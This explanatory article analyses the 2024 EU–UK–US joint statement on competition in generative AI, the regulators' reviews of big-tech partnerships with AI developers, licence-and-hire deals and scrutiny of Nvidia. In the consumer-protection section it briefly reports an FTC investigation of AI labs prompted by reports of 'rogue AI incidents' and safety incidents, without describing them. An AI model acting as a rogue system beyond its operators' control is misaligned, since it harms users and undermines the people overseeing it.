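# The 2024 US, UK and EU joint statement on competition in generative AI

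## What the four authorities signed and what it committed them to

On 23 July 2024, four officials who led competition enforcement in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States published a short, non-binding joint statement on generative AI, the kind of artificial intelligence that produces text, images and other content. *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) lists three risks to competition in the industry, gives three principles for protecting it, and commits the officials' authorities to using their existing powers.

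Margrethe Vestager signed for the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which enforces EU competition law and reviews large mergers. Sarah Cardell signed as chief executive of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, investigates anti-competitive conduct and enforces consumer law. In the United States, two agencies share antitrust enforcement, and the head of each signed. Jonathan Kanter ran the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department (DOJ), which takes antitrust cases to the federal courts and can prosecute price-fixing as a crime. Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also polices unfair or deceptive business practices.

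A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many products, such as chatbots. Foundation models are in the middle of what the industry calls the AI stack, which runs from chips and cloud computing through models to the products people use. Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals without losing its business to competitors. A firm can generally hold market power lawfully, but it may break the law if it uses that power to exclude rivals. Much of the statement concerns firms that have market power in one layer of the stack, or in an older digital market next to it, and could use it in another layer.

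### Why the statement came in July 2024

Much of the statement's text draws on earlier work by the CMA. According to the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the authority began studying foundation models on 4 May 2023 and published a first report on 18 September. The report proposed seven principles for firms, which the CMA had reduced to six by April 2024 by merging "flexibility" into "choice". JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models* lists the six as access, diversity, choice, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. Access means that developers can readily obtain the key inputs for building a model: specialised chips, computing capacity, data and expert staff. According to the CMA's *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association ABA Chairs Showcase on AI*, fair dealing rules out practices such as anti-competitive bundling or tying, where a firm sells products only as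 a package, and self-preferencing, where a firm favours its own products over rivals' on a platform it controls.

The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024), the update paper of 11 April, expressed much more concern than a list of principles suggests. CMA staff had found more than 90 partnerships involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple or the chip supplier Nvidia. These were investments or commercial agreements between a large technology firm and an AI developer that stopped short of a full purchase. The paper mainly argued that some large firms might have both the ability and the incentive to shape AI markets in their own interest. Their hold on key inputs and on the routes by which products reach customers would give them the ability, and the chance that AI would disrupt their existing businesses would give them the incentive.

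The FTC also opened an inquiry on 25 January 2024, ordering Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their generative AI investments and partnerships (Benton Institute, *FTC Launches Inquiry into Generative AI Investments and Partnerships*, 2024). It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies without accusing them of breaking the law.

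By July the authorities had questions and a working theory, but few findings. They went public anyway because they wanted to move earlier than they had against the large digital platforms. In the statement, they cited their "experience with digital markets" and undertook to address risks before these became "entrenched or irreversible harms". The economic case for acting early rests on tipping. If a model improves with the data its users generate, or a service gains value as more people join it, a small lead can grow until one or two providers hold the whole market. The CMA had warned in April that some AI markets might tip this way, though it added that others might lack the necessary features. In markets that have those features, rivals may be gone before an authority can prove harm.

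### The risks and the principles

The first risk the statement lists is concentrated control of key inputs. Chips, computing capacity, data and expertise are all critical to building a foundation model. The signatories feared that a few companies could exploit bottlenecks in these inputs and hold back disruptive innovation or steer it to their own advantage.

The next risk is that large digital firms could entrench or extend their market power. These firms already had advantages when AI emerged, including control of the channels through which AI services reach people and businesses. They could use these advantages to protect themselves from disruption, or to carry the positions they gained in the last technological shift into the new markets.

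The last item on the list is arrangements between key players, such as partnerships and investments. The signatories accepted that some may be harmless, but warned that a major firm could use others to undermine or co-opt a competitive threat.

All three appear in the CMA's April paper, in the same order. The April paper goes further, though, by naming companies and listing features that would make a partnership more worrying, such as one party already holding power over a critical input. The July statement does neither, probably because four authorities had to sign it. They apply three different bodies of law, and some had cases open against the firms in question.

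The principles ask the following of firms:

- Fair dealing asks firms with market power not to use exclusionary tactics. The signatories' reasoning was that such tactics deepen a firm's "moats" and discourage other companies from investing.
- Interoperability asks firms to let AI products, services and inputs work with those of other suppliers. A business could then replace one company's model with another's without rebuilding the software around it.
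- Choice asks firms not to lock customers in. It also asks incumbents not to use investments in newcomers to sidestep merger control, the law under which an authority may review, change or block a deal that shifts control of a business.

The joint statement's sharpest warning concerns interoperability. Firms that refuse to open their systems often argue that doing so would expose users' data or create a security hole. The joint statement says any such claim "will be closely scrutinized". The authorities did not reject this defence, but they said they would want to see the evidence for it. The defence is sometimes valid, since connecting an outside AI product to a person's email does create new ways to steal the email.

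The joint statement keeps two of the CMA's six principles, fair dealing and choice, under their own names. It includes diversity as part of choice and covers access mainly as a concern about inputs. It touches briefly on transparency in a passage on consumers, and has nothing that really corresponds to accountability.

The principles' force depended on where a firm did business. Pinsent Masons' *International AI competition statement signals joint commitment by antitrust enforcers* points out that they mirror the core of the EU's Digital Markets Act and the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Both laws let an authority impose conduct rules on powerful digital firms without first proving an abuse. AI was not on the EU act's list of regulated services, but the Commission considered it covered when it was built into a designated service, such as a search engine or an operating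 system. The American agencies had no such statute, so they would have to pursue fair dealing, interoperability and choice through ordinary antitrust cases and win each one in court.

### Creators, algorithms and consumers

Beyond the numbered risks, the signatories mentioned several others more briefly. One is monopsony, or market power on the buyer's side. If only a few AI companies buy articles, pictures or music, the people who make them have to take the price offered. The signatories hoped that a choice among buyers would limit this.

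Algorithmic collusion can arise in any market where sellers use AI, whether or not AI developers compete well with one another. Rivals might use an algorithm to share sensitive information or fix prices without meeting. According to a law-firm analysis on JD Supra, the DOJ had already filed statements of interest, which give a court the government's view, in American cases that alleged price-fixing through pricing software. The signatories also mentioned algorithms that unfairly charge customers different prices.

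The authorities also warned that AI could "turbocharge" deceptive and unfair practices that harm consumers. For example, a firm may use consumers' data unfairly or deceptively to train models, or expose commercial secrets by training on business customers' data. The authorities also wanted people to know, where relevant, when a product uses AI. The statement assigns this work to the CMA, the DOJ and the FTC, which it describes as having consumer protection authority. Pinsent Masons also count the Commission among consumer enforcers, but the Commission is not on the signatories' own list, which is the better guide to who promised what.

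The CMA has since gained the power, under the 2024 act, to decide for itself that a firm has broken consumer law and to fine it. Previously it had to go to court. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, counts 20 investigations opened under the new regime, with fines of more than £11.8 million since April 2026. The six most recent targets include Ryanair and Microsoft, so the enforcement is general rather than focused on AI.

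The FTC's later action targets AI developers directly. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 30 September 2026 that the agency would examine firms including OpenAI and Anthropic after reports of rogue AI incidents. Two weeks later, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) confirmed the demands for documents. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that on 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation rests on the FTC's power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it belongs under the statement's consumer heading and provides little evidence about the competition risks.

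### What the signatures were worth in law

The statement creates no duty for any company and no right that a rival or customer could enforce. It sets no deadline or joint procedure and gives the four authorities no new legal powers. The signatories wrote that their decisions would always remain "sovereign and independent". They were working to share an understanding of the issues "as appropriate" and would use their powers "where appropriate", which leaves each authority to decide when to do either.

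Two of the authorities repeated the point in their press releases. The FTC wrote that US decision-making would stay independent and sovereign. The CMA said in a note to editors that signing did not change its merger review process in three open cases, on Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft and Inflection, and Amazon and Anthropic. The CMA's chief executive had just endorsed the claim that partnerships could be used to co-opt competitors, so without the note a company under review might have argued that the authority had already made up its mind.

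A text like this can still show staff, companies and courts what an authority's leadership considers important, and give officials in three jurisdictions a common vocabulary, which helps when they review the same deal at the same time. The American agencies and the Commission already had a forum for part of this, a joint dialogue on technology competition that they had run since 2021 and that had met as recently as April 2024. The G7 competition authorities issued their own communiqué in October 2024.

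The joint statement can also change what firms do before anyone opens a case. The JD Supra analysis told companies to expect scrutiny of minority investments and partnerships even where the parties did not compete, held no large market share, or made a deal that fell short of a merger. A lawyer who reads that will ask different questions about the next deal. Alan Davis, a competition lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, thought the American signatures were significant because most large technology firms and AI start-ups are in the United States.

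The statement cannot replace a legal case. No authority can fine a company for breaching the statement's interoperability principle. An authority must use a statutory power to obtain documents, and to block a deal it must show that the deal falls within merger control and harms competition under the local test. An authority that reviews a troubling partnership and takes no action does not break a promise, since it promised only to act where appropriate.

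The JD Supra analysis also raised the best objection made at the time. The signatories never defined generative AI, or AI markets, ecosystems or firms, so a company could not tell whether the warning applied to it. The natural reply is that a text without legal effect does not need the definitions of a statute. Each authority has to define the market afresh in any case it brings, and the signatories said that competition questions in AI would be "fact-specific". A definition written in July 2024 would also have become outdated.

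I find that reply is right about the law and only partly right about the purpose.

The statement's warning could influence only firms that recognised it applied to them. The largest platforms would almost certainly have recognised themselves in the references to "large incumbent digital firms", but a mid-sized cloud company or a well-funded start-up had much less indication that the warning covered it.

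### After the signatories left office

A non-binding text depends heavily on the people who signed it, and at least three of the four had left their posts by September 2026. Teresa Ribera has replaced Vestager at the Commission, and Andrew Ferguson has replaced Khan as FTC chair.

Leadership changes at the DOJ's Antitrust Division have been more disorderly. Gail Slater, who followed Kanter, was ousted and moved to a law firm (Law360, *Gail Slater To Join White & Case After DOJ Ouster*). Samia (2026), in *DOJ Antitrust Chief Assefi and Dhillon, Department's Civil Rights Head, Consider Leaving*, described Omeed Assefi as acting head in April 2026. In late June, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct oversight of the division without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. President Trump's nominee for the permanent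 post, Adam Candeub, faced questions from Democrats about his independence at an August hearing (Law360, *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence*).

None of these people has to reaffirm or repeal the statement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leaders of Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission, European Commission and U.K. Competition*, the press release that announced it, now carries a banner marking it as archived content that may be outdated. That is weak evidence of a change of policy, because the department may still agree with what it has archived. The successors' own remarks are a better guide. On 14 September 2026, Ribera argued that the EU must keep its rules for large technology firms and AI even if they cause conflict with other countries, according to RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026). That is close to the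 spirit of the 2024 text, although it defends EU law rather than a joint approach.

### Safety cooperation between rivals

The signatories addressed collusion between rivals through algorithms but not cooperation between rivals to make AI safer, a question their successors faced two years later. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. AI companies had also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

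Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that on 15 September Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. Two days later, the EU's antitrust chief presented competition as a way to reduce the risk from AI and raised the need to regulate the companies, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. By October the Trump administration was calling the companies' request for exemptions "moat-digging", which is close to the language the 2024 signatories had used about exclusionary tactics.

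American courts judge most cooperation between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Shared safety testing should usually pass. An agreement to delay new models is much harder to defend, because any benefit would be to safety, not competition. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, pointed out that the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) arguably rules out weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. In that case, the Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe work.

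Khan thinks existing law, the courts and the FTC can deal with dangerous AI products, according to *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp, 2026). Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, is unconvinced. He argues that such enforcement comes after the harm, and that if it were enough, it would be hard to explain why so many private bodies set safety standards in advance for things like building materials and electrical products. The Chamber, a business lobby, says most of its contributors did not want an exemption from Congress but did want the agencies to answer promptly when companies ask in advance whether a particular safety plan would be lawful. It gives no head count. The DOJ can already give such answers through business review letters, and the FTC through advisory opinions.

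## Partnerships and investments between large firms and AI developers

When one company buys another, the two stop competing, and a merger authority can ask whether customers will suffer. A partnership leaves both companies in business, so any harm must come from the terms of their agreement.

Exclusivity is the most direct way a partnership can limit competition. If a developer must buy all its computing capacity from one cloud provider, rival providers lose a customer big enough to justify new data centres, and the developer can no longer threaten to leave. If the provider also has the sole right to sell the developer's models through its cloud, any business that wants those models has to become its customer. A spending commitment can have some of the same effects, because a developer that owes one provider billions of dollars has less to spend with another.

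Large cloud providers also build their own models, so their partners are often their rivals. A provider that sees a partner's revenue, customers and training methods can copy what works. A board seat or a right to be consulted lets it discourage plans that threaten its own products. Even a silent investor has less reason to compete hard against a company whose profits it shares.

The argument for these partnerships is that few start-ups can raise enough from ordinary investors to train a leading model, while cloud providers have both the money and the chips. Amazon said its investment in Anthropic was helping "to spur entry and competition in generative AI", according to Computing's *CMA clears Amazon’s £3bn investment into AI start-up Anthropic*. The CMA accepts part of this argument, agreeing that partnerships can give developers scarce inputs and bring their models to market faster. The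 same deal may create a challenger to one incumbent while tying that challenger to another, and which effect is larger depends on the terms.

### What the FTC learned from the contracts

Most of those terms are confidential, and the FTC used its 6(b) study to obtain them. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from January of that year, covers five firms and three partnerships. Staff compiled these figures from public reports and company announcements:

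| Partnership | Investment | Developer's cloud spending commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before counting any commitment tied to the latest $4 billion invested |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had reportedly promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested in Anthropic. Staff called this pattern "circular spending". Much of the investor's money comes back as revenue, which limits how much the investor can lose. One provider noted internally that it could resell the infrastructure or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. At least one provider had publicly described its investment and the cloud contract as separate decisions, but staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw them as linked.

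The partnerships gave the cloud providers equity, a share of revenue, and varying rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. Developers got discounted computing, engineering help and a route to the providers' business customers. At least one agreement barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before releasing it on its partner's cloud, or from keeping a better version for its own service.

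The providers received fairly detailed information from their partners. One received weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on a partner's outputs. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive. In one document, a provider's executives agreed that it made little sense to pay for generative AI twice, given what they had already invested in their partner. That document is the closest the study comes to showing lost competition, because it suggests the partnership was replacing work the provider might have done itself. It does not prove it, though, since all three providers continued to offer their own models.

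Staff named three areas to watch:

- Access to inputs: a provider might favour its partner when computing capacity or skilled engineers are scarce. In 2023 one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity. Staff did not know whether this was still true.
- Switching costs: contracts and technology can both make it hard for a developer to leave. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's Azure cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later.
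- Sensitive information: a provider learns things about its partner's models, finances and customers that other companies cannot see, and may use them in competing products.

The study did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Staff did not define a market or collect evidence from companies outside the three partnerships, and an antitrust case would need both. They also had to anonymise much of what they found, so readers often cannot tell which partnership a given clause comes from.

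Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the FTC's chair days later, voted to publish the report but dissented from its section on areas to watch. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, he argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships themselves. He advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

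He was right about the limits of the study, but staff had stated those limits themselves, and he quoted them doing so. The disagreement was over whether an agency should publish hedged concerns. His criticism fits some of the concerns better than others. Staff had little evidence that any provider had withheld capacity to hurt its partner's rivals, so that concern was largely a forecast. They did have contracts and internal documents showing that sensitive information reached the providers, although its eventual effect on competition was speculative.

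Later events somewhat weaken the concern about lock-in. In a quarterly results statement, Nvidia announced an investment in Anthropic, which was expanding its use of Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's commitments to Amazon and Google had evidently not prevented it from using a third large provider. A smaller developer might not have had the bargaining power to do the same.

### How a legal test decided the Microsoft and OpenAI case

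The CMA examined a narrower question than the FTC, namely whether Microsoft's control over OpenAI had increased in a way that UK merger law lets the CMA review. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets out three levels of control. Material influence is the ability to influence a company's policy, for example by vetoing a proposal. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy in practice. A controlling interest gives full legal control. The CMA can review a deal when an investor reaches any of these levels or moves up from one to the next. It normally has four months to do so, counted from the deal's completion or from when the material facts become public, whichever is later.

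Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since its first investment, of $1 billion, in 2019. OpenAI initially told the CMA that Microsoft did not have this influence. The CMA concluded that it did, but this did little harm to Microsoft because influence acquired in 2019 was too old to review.

The CMA had twice taken no action on the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2019 its staff saw no need to investigate because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. In January 2023, Microsoft invested another $10 billion and sent the CMA a briefing note. The CMA decided that Microsoft had probably held material influence over OpenAI all along and that the new agreements had not changed this. It could then establish jurisdiction only by showing that Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control.

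The events of November 2023 gave the CMA a reason to investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. On 17 November the board of the non-profit that governs OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him to run a new research lab. A large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft said it would hire any who wanted to join. By the evening of 21 November OpenAI had announced Altman's return and a largely new board. The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December.

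After reading the companies' internal documents, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had been influential in the events around Altman's dismissal from OpenAI and his return, but had not driven them. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before the dismissal became public. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's own executives and staff organised the petition, and Microsoft's indirect influence over the new board was not decisive. The conclusion is persuasive for that week, because a company that determined OpenAI's policy would be unlikely to learn of the dismissal so late.

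The harder question was computing, which Microsoft alone had supplied to OpenAI for years. The CMA found that this gave Microsoft a way to put significant pressure on OpenAI. In January 2025, with the inquiry still open, the companies loosened the arrangement. Microsoft moved to a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could buy from others whatever Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. This allowed for Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on infrastructure. Microsoft kept exclusivity over OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models.

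The remaining evidence was mixed. OpenAI consulted Microsoft in 2023 about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI also made a deal with Apple, raised money from new investors and launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers.

On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. Because control had not changed, there was no merger to review. The CMA gave particular weight to recent changes that had reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for computing.

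The law firm Macfarlanes pointed out that the partnership had changed during the 15-month inquiry, potentially in response to it. OpenAI's fast-growing need for computing could also plausibly explain the new terms. The CMA was judging Microsoft's control as it stood in March 2025, whatever the reason for the change, so companies in a long inquiry can improve their position by giving up some control before it ends. The CMA faced no pressing statutory deadline for most of that time. Its official case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), dates the formal launch to 4 March 2025, one day before the decision.

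The CMA never ruled on whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI harmed competition, because it lacked jurisdiction. It had worried that Microsoft could restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models in markets where Microsoft was already strong, such as cloud computing and office software. It said its decision did not mean the partnership raised no concerns, so calling the deal "cleared" is misleading.

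### The CMA's four other reviews

| Deal | Decision | Result | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft/Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No jurisdiction | No material influence |
| Microsoft/Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Cleared | A merger, but not one that raised enough concern about competition |
| Amazon/Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | No jurisdiction | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share of supply were too small |
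| Alphabet/Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No jurisdiction | Did not qualify under the merger provisions of the Enterprise Act 2002 |

The case of Mistral, a French developer, was easy to decide. Microsoft had put €15 million into bonds that would convert into less than 1% of the company. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA explained that a contract for computing or distribution can confer material influence without any shareholding if it makes the developer dependent on the other party. Exclusivity or limits on how the developer sells its technology would suggest such dependence. Mistral got most of its computing elsewhere and sold its models through several platforms, so it was not dependent on Microsoft.

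Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic allowed it to advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Amazon also had the right to be told first about any potential change of control, with time to make a counteroffer. Amazon, unlike Microsoft, consistently denied having material influence. The CMA left that question open in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) because the deal met neither of the two alternative size tests. Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied 25% in the UK.

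These tests measure sales, so they can miss a young company whose importance lies in its technology. To catch more such deals, UK law has since January 2025 also allowed the CMA to review a merger where one party has a 33% share of supply and UK turnover above £350 million, provided the other has a sufficient link to the UK. A large cloud provider could meet that test even if its partner sold very little in Britain, although the CMA would still have to show that the provider had at least material influence over its partner.

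The CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) also ended before the authority considered whether the partnership would harm competition. The CMA ruled on competition in only one of the five reviews, Microsoft/Inflection.

### The Commission and the Illumina judgment

EU merger law applies only when one company gains lasting, decisive influence over another, whereas UK law requires only material influence. The Commission began checking in January 2024 whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI met the EU test. Fortune (2024) reported that by May regulators saw no need for a formal investigation, because the partnership fell short of a takeover. Vestager confirmed the conclusion in June and said the Commission was asking about the partnership's exclusivity clauses under ordinary antitrust law, which does not require control.

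In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and licensed its technology. The European Commission considered this a merger in substance, since Microsoft had acquired what it needed to take Inflection's place in the market. But Inflection's revenue was far below the level at which companies must notify the Commission of a deal.

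Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states ask the Commission to review a deal that falls below the EU thresholds, if the deal affects trade between member states and threatens competition in the states making the request. It was originally meant to help countries that had no merger law of their own. In 2021 the Commission began encouraging states to refer deals that their own laws did not allow them to review, so that it could review large companies' purchases of promising start-ups with few sales. It used this approach against Illumina, an American gene-sequencing company that was buying Grail, a cancer-test developer with no revenue in Europe.

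On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in *Illumina v Commission* that the Commission had exceeded its powers, because a member state that has a merger law cannot refer a deal that falls outside that law. Seven states that had asked the Commission to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection withdrew their requests after the judgment. Later that month the Commission dropped the matter without deciding whether the deal harmed competition.

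The judgment limited which states can refer small deals to the Commission. A state can still do so if its own law lets it call in such deals, and Italy soon referred Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai. But the Commission now depends on a state having that power and a reason to use it.

No authority blocked a partnership or ordered changes to one in the reviews described so far, but the scrutiny may still have had some effect. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, and press reports cited by the FTC linked the move to antitrust pressure. Scrutiny may also have contributed to the loosening of OpenAI's computing contract, though the evidence for this is weaker.

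### Licence-and-hire deals

Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection was an early licence-and-hire deal, in which a firm licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff instead of buying the company. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June 2024, and Google made one with Character.AI that August. Each start-up's chief executive took a senior AI post at the larger company.

In the United States, companies must notify the FTC and the DOJ of certain large acquisitions before completing them. A non-exclusive licence and job offers to a start-up's staff do not normally trigger that duty. The start-up also continues to exist as a legal entity, even if it has lost the people who made it a competitor. British law was flexible enough to cover such an arrangement. The law firm Linklaters noted that the CMA found it had jurisdiction over Microsoft/Inflection. The authority treated the team,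 its know-how and the licensed technology together as a business that had changed hands.

The largest American test so far is Nvidia's deal with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running trained AI models. The companies announced it on 24 December 2025. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. In a March 2026 letter to Nvidia, Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put the price at $20 billion and wrote that the deal appeared "structured to evade scrutiny". Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts the price at $17 billion.

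The DOJ opened an inquiry shortly after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to a *New York Times* report that Reuters relayed in September 2026. The DOJ is reportedly examining whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust review. It could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to unwind the transaction. The DOJ has reached no conclusion and may find nothing wrong, according to 许's report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, *规避反垄断审查？*. The inquiry runs alongside a wider DOJ investigation of Nvidia's conduct, as Stan (2026) notes in *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

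In *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, Stanciuc (2026) explains why the case would be hard to prove. The legal test is usually whether control of a company has changed, and licensing Groq's technology did not put Nvidia in charge of the start-up. Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. The Justice Department would have to argue that the deal still worked as a merger. The price gives that argument some support. Groq's last valuation was about $7 billion, according to 许, so Nvidia paid well over twice the value of the whole company for a non-exclusive licence and a group of employees.

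Motive could also matter, because under the American notification rules the agencies must disregard any device that companies adopt to avoid filing and look at the substance of the deal. If the DOJ relies on that rule, the penalty would be small. The maximum is a little over $50,000 a day, or about $20 million for a full year's delay, which is a tenth of one percent of a $20 billion price. A company that wanted to move quickly could treat that as an ordinary cost.

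According to 许, Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC, too, had begun to examine whether companies designed such deals to escape review. The scrutiny does not seem to have deterred Nvidia. On 22 August, while the DOJ's inquiry was open, Wallstreetcn reported that Nvidia planned to pay $6 billion to license models from the AI developer Poolside, invest another $1 billion in it and hire more than 100 of its staff.

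## Control of chips, computing capacity and other key inputs

Nvidia can afford such deals because it leads the market for the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. The first risk in the joint statement is that a company with this much control over a scarce input will use that control against firms it competes with in other markets.

The most direct way to do this is to refuse to supply a rival. But when demand exceeds supply, it can be enough for the supplier to choose which customers wait. Suppose a cloud company buys most of its AI chips from one supplier and is considering a competitor's. If it fears that its next order will arrive six months late, it may drop the idea even if the competing chip is cheaper, and the supplier may never have to make a threat. That makes unfair rationing hard to prove, since a supplier that shares out scarce chips fairly also leaves some customers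 waiting. American courts also rarely force even a monopolist to deal with its rivals.

A chip supplier might tie its chips to another product, such as the networking equipment that connects them. A rival with better networking equipment then loses the sale, because the buyer cannot do without the chips. The usual defence is that the two products work better together, which is often true in a data centre.

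A supplier that makes its own models can also favour them. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Gail Slater, the DOJ's former antitrust chief, worries that a dominant cloud provider could give its own AI products better prices or priority access to computing capacity. Rival developers could still buy capacity from that provider, but their products would cost more or run more slowly.

All of these tactics are more effective when switching suppliers is difficult, because customers who can leave easily will do so when terms get worse. Developers who have written software for CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming platform, may have to rework it before it runs well on another company's chips. Cloud customers may have to pay to move their data out and then rebuild their applications around another provider's tools.

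Cloud infrastructure, meaning rented processing, storage and networking, is highly concentrated. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) estimated that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had 30–40% of the market in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024. Google was third with 5–10%. Developers also commit large sums to these providers. According to FTC staff figures, Anthropic committed at least $7 billion to Amazon and Google.

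None of this proves misuse. High profits attract competitors, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all now design AI chips of their own.

### The Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia

The DOJ began investigating Nvidia's conduct under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. Stan reports that the investigation covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other firms and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. Such pressure could include the rationing and tying described above, although the reports do not say exactly what the DOJ suspects.

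The DOJ has announced no case against Nvidia, and it cannot make the company change its conduct without a court victory or a settlement. The lack of a case after several years could mean that the evidence is weak, but it could also reflect turnover in the antitrust division's leadership or the difficulty of the market.

France's competition authority, which did not sign the joint statement, may reach a result sooner. It said in July that its own long-running investigation of Nvidia was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

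The FTC is reportedly investigating another chip company, Arm, which licenses the basic designs for many of the world's processors. Arm has begun to compete in data-centre chips, so some of its licensees are now also its rivals. According to Bologa, the inquiry concerns whether Arm is using its control of those designs to gain an advantage in data-centre chips. A licensor could do that by charging rivals more or by keeping its best designs for its own chips. The FTC has made no public finding against Arm.

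### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the platform where developers share open AI models and data for anyone to use. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion and said it expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Unlike the Groq deal, this is an outright acquisition, so the American agencies can review it before it closes.

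The DOJ is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan. The inquiry is at an early stage, and the report's account of it comes from two unnamed people. The DOJ declined to comment but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. That is an odd thing for an antitrust enforcer to volunteer. It may mean that the department sees competition as the way to advance AI, or that it is reluctant to hinder the leading American chipmaker.

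The concern is more about what Nvidia could do with Hugging Face's platform than about the loss of a direct competitor, because the two companies mostly do different things. Developers who download models from Hugging Face also rely on its software to run them, and that software works with several makes of chip. If Nvidia owned Hugging Face, new features could come to Nvidia's chips first and work less well on others. Nvidia might also learn which models were gaining users on rival hardware.

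Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open. According to Bologa, Nvidia says the platform will keep working with a range of chip, cloud and AI companies, but it is also seeking exclusive arrangements that would tie the platform to its own products. Even if Nvidia keeps the platform open for anyone to upload and download models, support for other companies' chips could slowly fall behind. No authority can yet enforce the promise, though one could make it binding as a condition of approving the deal.

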